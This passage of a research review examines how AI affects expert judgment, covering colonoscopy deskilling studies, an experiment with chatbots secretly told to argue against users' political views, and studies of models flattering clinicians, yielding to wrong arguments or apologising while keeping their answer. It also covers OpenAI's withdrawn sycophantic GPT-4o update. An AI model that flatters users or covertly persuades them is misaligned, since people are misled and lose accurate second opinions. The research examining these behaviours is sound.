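If the explanation is right, it also creates a problem for silent trials, which compare a model with ordinary practice. The comparison is misleading if the model has already changed that practice.

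### Fewer adenomas after AI became routine

The Polish study included many more patients and measured performance more directly. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study used the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether regular use of AI trains endoscopists or deskills them. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that helps endoscopists find growths during colonoscopies. From then on, whether they used it depended on the date of the colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

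The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before exposure to AI and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of −6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −10.5 to −1.6). The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience. Marcin Romańczyk, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI.

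Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives the most detailed criticism. Her main concern is that the clinics may have seen different kinds of patients in the two periods. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, but this cannot explain the result, because men are more likely to have adenomas and the change should have raised the detection rate. Other differences may have gone unrecorded, and Zhou notes that the paper does not make clear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to that group.

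The study also lacked a group of endoscopists who never used AI, so it can't rule out an ordinary change over time. Sánchez mentions seasonal variation as one possibility, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Workload is another possible cause. The 648 later colonoscopies include only those done without AI, so if the endoscopists did about as many with it, they were much busier than before and may have been more tired.

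The detection rate also doesn't show what kind of change took place. It depends on how many adenomas the endoscopists recognised, but nobody knows how many they missed or how often they suspected a harmless growth. They may have become worse at recognising adenomas, stricter about what to remove, or quicker to finish. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. She also cites an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when an AI was helping, so it is reasonable to guess that the endoscopists developed a lasting habit of searching less.

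The fall may matter less for patients than it seems. The average number of advanced adenomas found per patient was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063), and the endoscopists found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare for these numbers to be conclusive, but they don't suggest that the endoscopists missed more of the most dangerous growths.

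If exposure does reduce unaided detection, it could also make the AI look better than it is. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. Budzyń and colleagues say part of such gaps may come from endoscopists doing worse without AI after getting used to it. Zhou says that testing this would require checking whether the endoscopists in each trial had used AI before.

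### Two studies that found no deskilling

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period of using AI. Seven had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other six had performed more. The researchers counted how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or larger, because this can be measured without laboratory tests.

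| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced endoscopists while they were using it. Their detection rate afterwards, 36.3%, was higher than before the AI mostly because some of those with lower rates performed only a few colonoscopies in the last phase. When Pedersen and colleagues accounted for differences between endoscopists, this improvement nearly disappeared (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

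The experienced group is more comparable to the Polish endoscopists. Their odds ratio for the period after AI was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. This rules out a very large decline but not a fall of about 5 percentage points, which would be close to the Polish result. Three of the six experienced endoscopists found polyps less often after AI than before it, and the other three found them more often, which is consistent with chance.

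Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain why the two studies' results differ. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegians had stopped. So a decline could be real but fade once endoscopists get used to working alone again. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI much, since it didn't raise their detection rate. The Norwegian study had no group that never used AI, so growing experience could have hidden some deskilling, especially among the less experienced.

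*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one centre in Japan for three years. Half the rooms had AI, and the researchers matched patients from the two kinds of room to get 4,712 comparable colonoscopies. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived later improved even when they worked without it. Those with lower rates showed no significant change without AI.

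The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) calls these results reassuring, though it notes that developers of the AI were among the authors. It also says the decline in Poland occurred especially among less experienced endoscopists, which seems inconsistent with the long experience of everyone in that study. Like the Norwegian study, the Japanese one cannot separate the effect of AI from the improvement that three years of practice might have brought anyway.

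A letter in response, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points to a different problem in the Japanese data. Endoscopists found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, and the rate for invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that AI draws attention to tiny, mostly harmless growths and away from serious ones. This concerns judgments made while the AI is on, but it also shows that an endoscopist's overall detection rate could stay the same after exposure while the kinds of growths they find change. The Japanese team maintained that it had found no deskilling but agreed that the results call for caution.

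These studies do not settle whether AI deskills experienced endoscopists. The Polish study found a decline large enough to take seriously, but the two longer studies did not find one, and all three lacked a comparison group of endoscopists who had not been exposed to AI.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Long exposure to an AI sometimes changes people's views only slightly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

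Eight weeks of this shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Their opinions shifted by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The hidden arguments were rare, and 40% of the people who were supposed to receive them never did. But more exposure did not seem to change opinions more. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect grew. The arguments may have been too brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

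Some of the gap may also come from fading, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. In a side experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Their views moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. A focused conversation can therefore affect views for weeks, even though scattered remarks over eight weeks had very little effect.

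Annotation is closer to the focused conversation, because an annotator who works with pre-annotations sees the model's answer on every item, perhaps hundreds of times a day. Participants in the tissue experiments saw ten wrong labels of the same kind in one sitting. The voters heard about basic income in an average of only two or three conversations over eight weeks.

The judgments also differ in how easily people can notice being influenced. People usually know what they think about a policy and can recognise an argument against it, but they find it harder to say where sad faces end and happy ones begin, so that boundary can move without anyone noticing. In the moving-dots experiment, the biased algorithm influenced people as much as the accurate one did, but they believed it had influenced them less.

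Experts' standards may fall somewhere in between. A pathologist or a peer reviewer can often give reasons for a judgment, as voters can for an opinion, and those reasons may keep it stable. The researchers at Duke, for example, showed no clear shift when they rated the same human-written idea again after reading a batch of AI ideas. But the hidden chatbot was arguing against what people already believed. A model that agrees with an expert may strengthen the expert's view more easily than the chatbot changed people's opinions.

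## Sycophancy: when the AI agrees with the expert

People often tell a chatbot what they think before asking for its opinion. A dermatologist might write, "This looks like psoriasis to me. Do you agree?" A sycophantic model tends to agree with her or flatter her whether or not she is right. In the clinical studies of deference, by contrast, the AI's answer did not depend on what the doctor thought.

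When a doctor consults a sycophantic model, it repeats her own answer, which she may mistake for a second opinion. Sycophancy should therefore make people more confident in the labels they already chose, whereas deference to an AI that reached its answer independently should move their labels towards the AI's.

Sycophancy could also make experts look more consistent. On difficult tasks, people change about a quarter of their labels when they judge the same items again. If an annotator kept half of the labels she would otherwise have changed because a model agreed with them, her self-agreement would rise from 75% to 87.5%, though the labels she kept might be no more accurate than the ones she would have switched to. Researchers who only checked whether her labels had moved towards the model's would miss this effect, because the model's answers had moved towards hers.

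### What agreement is worth

Suppose a doctor is 60% sure of a diagnosis, so the odds that she is right are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. When a model agrees with her, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if she is right / chance of agreement if she is wrong)

A model that always agrees has a 100% chance of agreeing in both cases. The ratio is 1, and she should stay at 60%.

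Suppose she believes that the model judged the case independently and is right 80% of the time. If only two diagnoses are plausible, such a model would agree with her 80% of the time when she is right and 20% of the time when she is wrong. Its agreement is therefore four times as likely if she is right, which raises her odds from 1.5 to 6 and her confidence from 60% to about 86%. If the model was sycophantic, she has gained 26 percentage points of confidence from no evidence. If she asks three times and counts each reply as a separate opinion, her confidence reaches 99%.

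Most models fall in between. For example, a model might be right 80% of the time on its own but suppress half of its disagreements. It then agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong, so its agreement should raise her confidence only to 69%. Its disagreement is much more informative. It disagrees 10% of the time when she is right and 40% of the time when she is wrong, the same ratio as for an independent model, so her confidence should fall to 27%. A user who knows that a model is sycophantic can therefore give its agreement less weight and still learn from its disagreement.

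### How often models give way

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first listed possible diagnoses on its own. It then saw the same case with a clinician's reasoning and was told to do its own analysis. The model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's in 65.8% of runs before it saw the clinician's reasoning and in 93.5% after.

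When the clinician's reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models left it out 5.4 percentage points more often on average. The effect ranged from almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Lopez and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary sycophancy because the clinician's ideas appear in the output as the model's own analysis, without any stated agreement, which makes the influence harder to notice.

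The team also simulated a clinician who argued with the model, either for the correct diagnosis when the model was wrong or for a plausible wrong one when the model was right. The last column of this table applies Bayes' rule to their results to show how confident a clinician should be after the model switches to her diagnosis, if she was still 60% sure after it first disagreed. This assumes that either she or the model was right at first.

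| Model | Gave way when the clinician was right | Gave way when the clinician was wrong | 60% should become |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 61% |
| Qwen3-80B without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 65% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 74% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 86% |
| Qwen3-80B with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 73% |

GPT-4o changed its answer in response to almost any argument, so the change was almost no evidence that the argument was correct. When GPT-5 with reasoning changed its answer, that was about as strong evidence as an independent opinion that is right 80% of the time. But it also rejected nearly three quarters of the correct arguments. A model can therefore avoid sycophancy by rejecting most arguments, but then it is not much use to a clinician who has noticed something it missed.

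Agreement with an expert isn't enough to show sycophancy, because the expert is often right. If a specialist is right in 90% of cases, a perfect model would agree with her 90% of the time. To separate sycophancy from accuracy, researchers can keep the case the same and change only the opinion the expert states. If a model endorses psoriasis when one dermatologist suggests it and eczema when another does, the difference cannot come from the case description, which was the same both times.

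Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, used this design with 308 exam-style questions. They told three models that a clinician had chosen an answer, and varied the clinician's rank. When Claude Sonnet 5 initially disagreed with the clinician, it switched to the clinician's answer 3.5% of the time if the clinician was presented as a medical student and 14.4% of the time if presented as a specialist. Some of this difference is reasonable, since specialists are right more often than students.

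Arguments had a larger effect than rank. When the researchers supplied a plausible but fabricated argument for a wrong answer, it overturned about 30% of previously correct decisions. Experts may therefore be especially likely to get false confirmation, because they have seniority and can give the kind of reasons that change a model's answer.

Even when the case is held fixed, a study needs another control, because a model may change its answer whenever anyone challenges it. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis over three turns without adding any symptoms. Nine models adopted the patient's belief in 23.2% of conversations on average, and in 32.1% when the belief was close to the correct diagnosis. In these close cases, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Some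 models also accepted a disease that the researchers had invented. Gemma 3 did so in half of its conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

In the control conversations, the patient expressed mild doubt but named no disease. This doubt changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who proposed a disease did. Some apparent agreement with the user is therefore a general tendency to change answers under pressure. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations about close alternatives, but usually to a diagnosis the patient had not suggested.

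A model can also sound as if it agrees while keeping its answer. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to users who disputed an earlier answer. The models validated the user in 85% of replies, for instance by apologising or praising the objection, but kept their original claim in 65%. In more than half of the replies with an explicit apology, the claim did not change. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

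These figures do not show whether the models should have changed their answers. The study also did not test how users interpret the models' replies. A hurried expert might read "You raise an excellent point" as a concession and miss that the model then repeated its original answer.

### What agreement does to people

In *What's the Difference?* (2026), Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues had 81 lay people, most of them under 35, each read eight descriptions of patients. For each patient, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a scripted AI recommendation that confirmed their choice in a random half of the cases and contradicted it in the others, so the AI's agreement carried no information about whether they were right.

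Participants' confidence rose by 0.96 points when the AI confirmed their diagnosis and fell by only 0.09 when it contradicted them. They changed their diagnosis in 1.2% of cases when the AI agreed and 45.7% when it disagreed. The researchers conclude that participants showed confirmation bias as well as deference, because someone who merely trusted the AI should have lost about as much confidence after contradiction as they gained after confirmation.

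This doesn't quite follow, because people rated their confidence in their final diagnosis, even if they had switched. In the earlier example, the doctor who trusts an independent model goes from 60% to 86% confident when it agrees. When it disagrees, she switches to the other diagnosis and is 73% confident in that one. Her confidence rises both times, but more after agreement, even though she has no confirmation bias. The participants who switched did become slightly more confident (+0.24), while those who kept their diagnosis became less confident (−0.36). Whatever the explanation, agreement that the researchers assigned at random made people more confident.

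Agreement can also keep people from discovering that they are wrong. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a careful reasoner who asks a chatbot for evidence and unknowingly receives examples chosen to fit her current guess. They show mathematically that she becomes more confident but, on average, gets no closer to the truth. This happens even if she has no confirmation bias, because she treats the examples as a fair sample.

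They tested this on 557 people recruited through Prolific, who had three rounds to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but it is easy to guess something narrower, such as "numbers that increase by two". In each new round, a chatbot supplied another sequence that fitted the rule.

| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
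| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chose examples that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chose examples that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Unmodified GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1 raised people's confidence only slightly, but it made a larger difference by not showing them examples that would have lowered it. Flattery seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples, since 11.8% of people found the rule with a version instructed to praise users enthusiastically. More people in the random group left before giving a final rating, which could have affected the comparison, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

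Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied personal conflicts in two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. Participants who got sycophantic AI replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who got non-sycophantic ones. The comparison does not show how either group would have judged the conflict without an AI.

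*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that sycophancy always entrenches people. In the study, 1,500 participants made decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an ordinary model, chatted with one that the researchers had made more sycophantic, or, for comparison, decided without any chat.

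The ordinary model gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but people who leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. The chat also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. Extra sycophancy weakened the convergence but did not push people further apart than no chat. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the AI to drive people apart.

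Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a sycophantic model's objections keep their full value as evidence. It also suggests that sycophancy should do the most harm when a model agrees more than its users are used to. People who used AI less than weekly did converge less.

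None of these experiments tested domain experts over several rounds. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig et al., 2024) is the closest study of experts. In it, 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen.

The researchers looked at cases in which an expert's first estimate was wrong. When the AI's estimate was wrong in the same direction and within 15 points of the expert's, it had a weight of 0.60 in the expert's final answer, and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.25. When the AI's estimate was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Experts were also more confident when the AI's estimate was close to their own (3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.24).

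This suggests that an AI that makes the same error as an expert can reassure them, but here the AI agreed by coincidence, without knowing the expert's estimate. The researchers did not randomly assign which images it would agree on, so those images may have looked clearer, which would raise confidence anyway. It is also hard to tell statistically which of two close estimates the final answer follows. The experts did not judge the images again without the AI, so the study cannot show whether any false confidence lasted.

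The idea that sycophantic models make experts more consistent but no more accurate is therefore still a prediction. To test it, researchers would have to give experts a model that agrees with a randomly chosen subset of their answers, then have them judge the same items again later without the model.

### Ratings that reward agreement

Human judgments can also make models more sycophantic. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. A model trained only to maximise its ratings would do best by agreeing every time, much as the model in Glickman and Sharot's experiment exaggerated a slight human bias.

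The next raters then judge answers from this more agreeable model. If they come to see its tone as normal, they may mark down answers that contradict the user, and their ratings will train the next model. This loop occurs only if ratings make models more agreeable and agreeable models change what raters want.

There is good evidence that ratings can make models more agreeable. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy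 in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because of the users' positive response. The testers' judgment was better than the ratings. If they had gradually become used to more agreeable models, they might not have noticed anything wrong.

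OpenAI's account is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it describes several changes made at once, so it does not show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. It also does not cover whether the update changed later raters' standards.

Experiments on what people prefer have had mixed results. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. A version instructed to put accuracy before agreement got an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, while the unmodified version got 4.41. In separate tests, the accuracy-first version still gave the right answer 81.9% of the time after repeated pushback, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified one. Raters who judge by satisfaction could therefore favour the less reliable model.

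The instructions may also have made the accurate version sound colder, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. People did not rate the two deliberately sycophantic versions above the unmodified one, and the more extreme of the two was right only 8.7% of the time under pressure. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

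On the other hand, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) found that most people preferred a sycophantic style when they could choose, because it made them feel understood. Its five studies had 3,075 participants, and one lasted three weeks. They covered personal advice, where people may value support more than they would when checking a diagnosis. Together, these results suggest that ratings favour a fairly agreeable model but do not necessarily make it increasingly agreeable.

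AI developers now test for sycophancy directly. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. Anthropic compares its models using an automated behavioural audit. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, it reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Measuring both is sensible because a developer who tracked only sycophancy could improve the score by training a model to disagree with everyone, including experts who are right.

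## Study designs that separate AI exposure from ordinary drift

To find out whether an AI has changed an expert's judgment, researchers have to compare her earlier labels with her later ones. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the difference between them has several parts:

observed change = effect of AI exposure + learning and fatigue + changes in the material + chance

Collecting more labels makes chance matter less, but it doesn't separate the other parts.

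The cases that experts judge can change a great deal between the periods being compared. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 117,065 scans for blood clots in the lungs, taken before and after hospitals introduced an AI system. Emergency departments supplied 56.1% of the scans before the AI arrived and 74.5% afterwards. Radiologists reported a clot in 10.11% of scans before and 10.25% after, but these similar rates don't show that their judgment stayed the same, because the mix of patients changed. Radiologists must have become readier to report clots if clots are less common in emergency patients than in others, and less ready if they are more common.

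Sánchez notes that the fall in adenoma detection at the Polish centres remained after adjustment for recorded differences (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Adjustment cannot account for unrecorded differences, such as how tired the endoscopists were.

### Hidden repeats

One way to rule out changes in the material is to show people the same items again. A hidden repeat is an item that appears a second time in the same task, unannounced. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used hidden repeats in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* to study a stylistic habit in papers on natural language processing (NLP). The phrase "rather than" was about seven times as frequent in papers from 2026 as in those from 2019.

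Two authors, both experienced NLP researchers, read 1,000 uses of the phrase without knowing which papers they came from, and labelled each use as annoying, legitimate or unsure. They worked through two batches on different days. In each batch, 40 of the early items appeared again later under new identifiers, giving 80 repeats per person. The first annotator gave the same label both times for 61 of the 80 repeated items, and the second did so for 67.

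These totals show how much the labels varied, but not in which direction. The team therefore used McNemar's test, which ignores unchanged labels and checks whether the others changed more often in one direction. If an annotator has not drifted, a change into "annoying" is as likely as a change out of it. The first annotator changed three labels into "annoying" and four out of it, a nearly even split (p = 1). The second changed two into "annoying" and none out of it. Without drift, two changes would go in the same direction half the time, so p = 0.5.

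The second annotator's result is almost uninformative because, with only two changes, the test can't give a p-value below 0.5, however strongly the annotator has drifted. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six changes, all in the same direction (2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.03). Both annotators found fewer than one use in ten annoying, so 80 repeats were unlikely to produce six changes.

The repeats also could not be used to detect a change between the two days, because each one was in the same batch as its original. There probably was a change, since the second annotator found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with little change within either batch. The batches contained different uses, which may explain some of the difference. Repeating items from the first batch in the second would have helped show whether the annotator's judgments had changed.

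Even well-placed repeats show only that a judgment has changed, so identifying the cause requires other evidence. The first annotator reported that the phrase grew more annoying with each encounter and that some patterns became noticeable only after a while. This matters less for the main comparison between 2019 and 2026 because Zamaraeva and colleagues mixed items from the two years in random order, so growing irritation should have affected both.

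### A control item in two waves of ratings

A control item repeated across rounds serves the same purpose as a hidden repeat within one round. In the Duke University study, 63 researchers each rated one human-written research idea, which was the control, and six AI-generated ideas in two waves a median of 23 days apart. They gave every idea an overall score and eight specific scores in each wave, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

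The control came from a published paper close to the rater's own field. A language model reformatted it to match the AI ideas so that raters would not recognize it by its style.

The control's overall score rose by 0.44 points on average, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.121). The team's threshold for a real change in one person's score was about 4.4 points. They derived it from the standard error of measurement, which was 1.585 points. This error is the typical distance between a single rating and the average the same person would give if they could judge the idea afresh many times.

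Both ratings contain this error, so the typical gap between them is larger than the error in either one. Variances add, which makes the typical gap √2 × 1.585 = 2.24 points even if the person's view has not changed. About 95% of such gaps lie within 1.96 times that figure:

minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

A researcher who gives an idea 5 in the first wave and 9 in the second has therefore not clearly changed her mind.

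This threshold applies to individuals. Averaging over 63 people reduces the typical gap from 2.24 to 2.24 / √63 = 0.28 points, so a much smaller shift can be detected in a group average. The observed rise of 0.44 points is still within the margin of error of about 0.56. A study would need about 200 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of that size.

The average also depends heavily on a few people. The Duke team repeated the analysis with several rules for removing outliers and got shifts between 0.31 and 0.48 points, with p-values from 0.036 to 0.226. Leaving out one researcher lowered the shift from 0.44 to 0.31, so that person's score must have risen by 8 or 9 points. The shift was significant only when the team removed three people. The team was right to keep everyone in its main analysis, because the study measures change and removing outliers discards the largest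 changes.

The weights that researchers gave to different criteria look steadier. Applicability and clarity counted most towards the overall score (coefficients of about 0.55 each), followed by how explicitly the idea linked action to outcome (0.50), effectiveness (0.45), originality (0.44) and ease of implementation (0.31). Social acceptability and departure from existing paradigms had no significant effect. None of the weights changed significantly between the waves, and the paper concludes that the structure of judgment remained stable. That may be right, but the smallest p-value after correction for multiple tests was 0.071, close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

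### Correcting for drift

The Duke team used the control to check whether an AI system had learned to produce better ideas. For each participant, the system generated 100 ideas and an automated evaluator chose six. In the first wave, the evaluator used weights the team had set by hand. The team then refitted the evaluator to the ratings of the 41 faculty members who answered the first survey, and used it to choose the second wave's ideas. On ideas held back for testing, the refitted evaluator had a prediction error of 1.86, compared with 15.35 for an evaluator that weighted all criteria equally.

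The AI ideas in the second wave scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first, which looks like a modest success. But the unchanged control had risen too, so the team subtracted its rise:

corrected gain = (AI ideas in wave 2 − AI ideas in wave 1) − (control in wave 2 − control in wave 1)

The rounded averages give 0.29 − 0.44 = −0.15. The exact result was −0.156 (95% confidence interval −0.766 to 0.454, p = 0.611). The authors conclude that the gains from tuning the system to first-wave ratings were temporary and disappeared once the analysis accounted for drift.

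The method is sound in principle, but the data do not support such a firm conclusion. The confidence interval includes both zero and 0.29, the entire original gain, so the tuning may have produced none of the improvement or all of it. The correction subtracts the control's full rise, which could itself be due to chance.

Most of the uncertainty comes from having only one control. Each person's score for the AI ideas is an average of six ratings, in which errors partly cancel, but the control's score is a single rating. If all ratings are equally noisy, the typical error in one person's corrected gain is:

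√2 × 1.585 × √(1/6 + 1/number of controls)

| Controls per wave | Typical error for one person | Margin of error for 63 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.42 points | ±0.61 |
| 3 | 1.58 points | ±0.40 |
| 6 | 1.29 points | ±0.33 |

The first row matches the interval the team reported, so ordinary scatter in the ratings is enough to explain the interval's width. Six controls would have nearly halved the margin, but the team used one because the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes and they did not want to tire people.

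The correction also assumes that ratings of the control and the AI ideas drifted by the same amount. They may not have, because the control came from a published and cited paper, and people rated it much higher than the AI ideas in both waves.

Other figures in the study suggest that 0.44 points may be too large a correction. The evaluator chose some of the same AI ideas in both waves. When the team left these out, the AI ideas improved by 0.57 points before correction and 0.12 after it (p = 0.703). The overall gain before correction was only 0.29, so the AI ideas that people rated twice probably rose by less than that. In a side study, 24 other researchers rated the same seven ideas in both waves, and their scores rose by just 0.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.51). Subtracting 0.13 instead of 0.44 would leave a gain of 0.16, so the result depends heavily on the choice of control.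 This alternative is no more certain than the published correction, because the side study included no faculty and its interval includes 0.44.

The study also can't show whether AI exposure caused any drift, because everyone rated AI ideas in both waves. The control may have come to look better next to weaker AI ideas, or people may have warmed to it because it was familiar. They may also have read something relevant in the three weeks between waves. The authors say they can't rule out familiarity, and they leave the mechanism open. They suggest a future second wave with three groups, who would see ideas chosen to suit researchers' tastes, to go against them, or without regard to them. Comparing these groups would show whether the kind of AI idea affects ratings, but it wouldn't show whether AI exposure itself does, because every group would still see AI ideas.

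### Crossover designs

In a crossover study, each person works both with and without the AI, in separate sessions, and researchers randomize which comes first. This counterbalancing handles general drift well. If everyone becomes stricter in the second session, the change affects as many sessions with AI as without it, so it cancels out.

Carryover need not cancel, as Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, explain. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that annotators working alone call 30% of comments offensive and that a strict AI raises this to 50%. When the AI is gone, annotators who have used it fall back only to 40%:

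| Order | First session | Second session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, then alone | 50% | 40% |
| Alone, then AI | 30% | 50% |

The AI's effect is 20 points in the first session but seems to be only 10 in the second, because the people now working alone are still influenced by the AI. The average of 15 is therefore too low. Counterbalancing gives the right answer only if working with the AI and working alone have equally large effects on the next session, which researchers can't know in advance. Also, no one works alone in both sessions, so the design can't measure ordinary drift separately.

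Many crossovers include a gap of several weeks, often called a washout period. Ho and Min advise basing its length on how quickly the effect should fade, and warn that time may not undo a change in the person. An annotator who has learned a model's rule may still apply it a month later. A gap helps researchers measure the AI's effect while it is on the screen, but in a study of carryover it removes some of the effect they want to measure, and the result applies only to what survives a gap of that length.

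A simple check is to compare the AI's effect in the first session with its effect in the second. In the example above, the difference between 20 and 10 points would reveal the carryover. But researchers often use crossovers when participants are scarce, and in a small study chance can create or hide such a difference.

The results of Baltay and colleagues' study of Hungarian students and knee X-rays are hard to interpret because the change in accuracy between sessions depended on which reference labels were used. The students were significantly less accurate in the second session when judged by the radiologists' verdicts (odds ratio 0.763, p = 0.008), but about equally accurate in both sessions when judged by the X-ray collection's own labels (odds ratio 1.018). The study found no detectable carryover between sessions (p = 0.554), though a study of this size could have missed a moderate effect.

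One comparison in the same study avoids the problem of drift between sessions. In the AI session, students gave a diagnosis for each X-ray, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis moments later. By the collection's labels, they changed 184 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 59 right ones to wrong ones. Some of these changes might also have happened on a second look without the AI, which the study did not test.

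The students gave most of their initial diagnoses after seeing the AI's answers to earlier X-rays, so these diagnoses can also reveal effects of exposure. They were correct 60.4% of the time, the same as in the session without AI. Using the AI therefore did not visibly help or harm the students' own accuracy within the session. It could still have changed which diagnoses they favoured, if they gained as many right answers as they lost.

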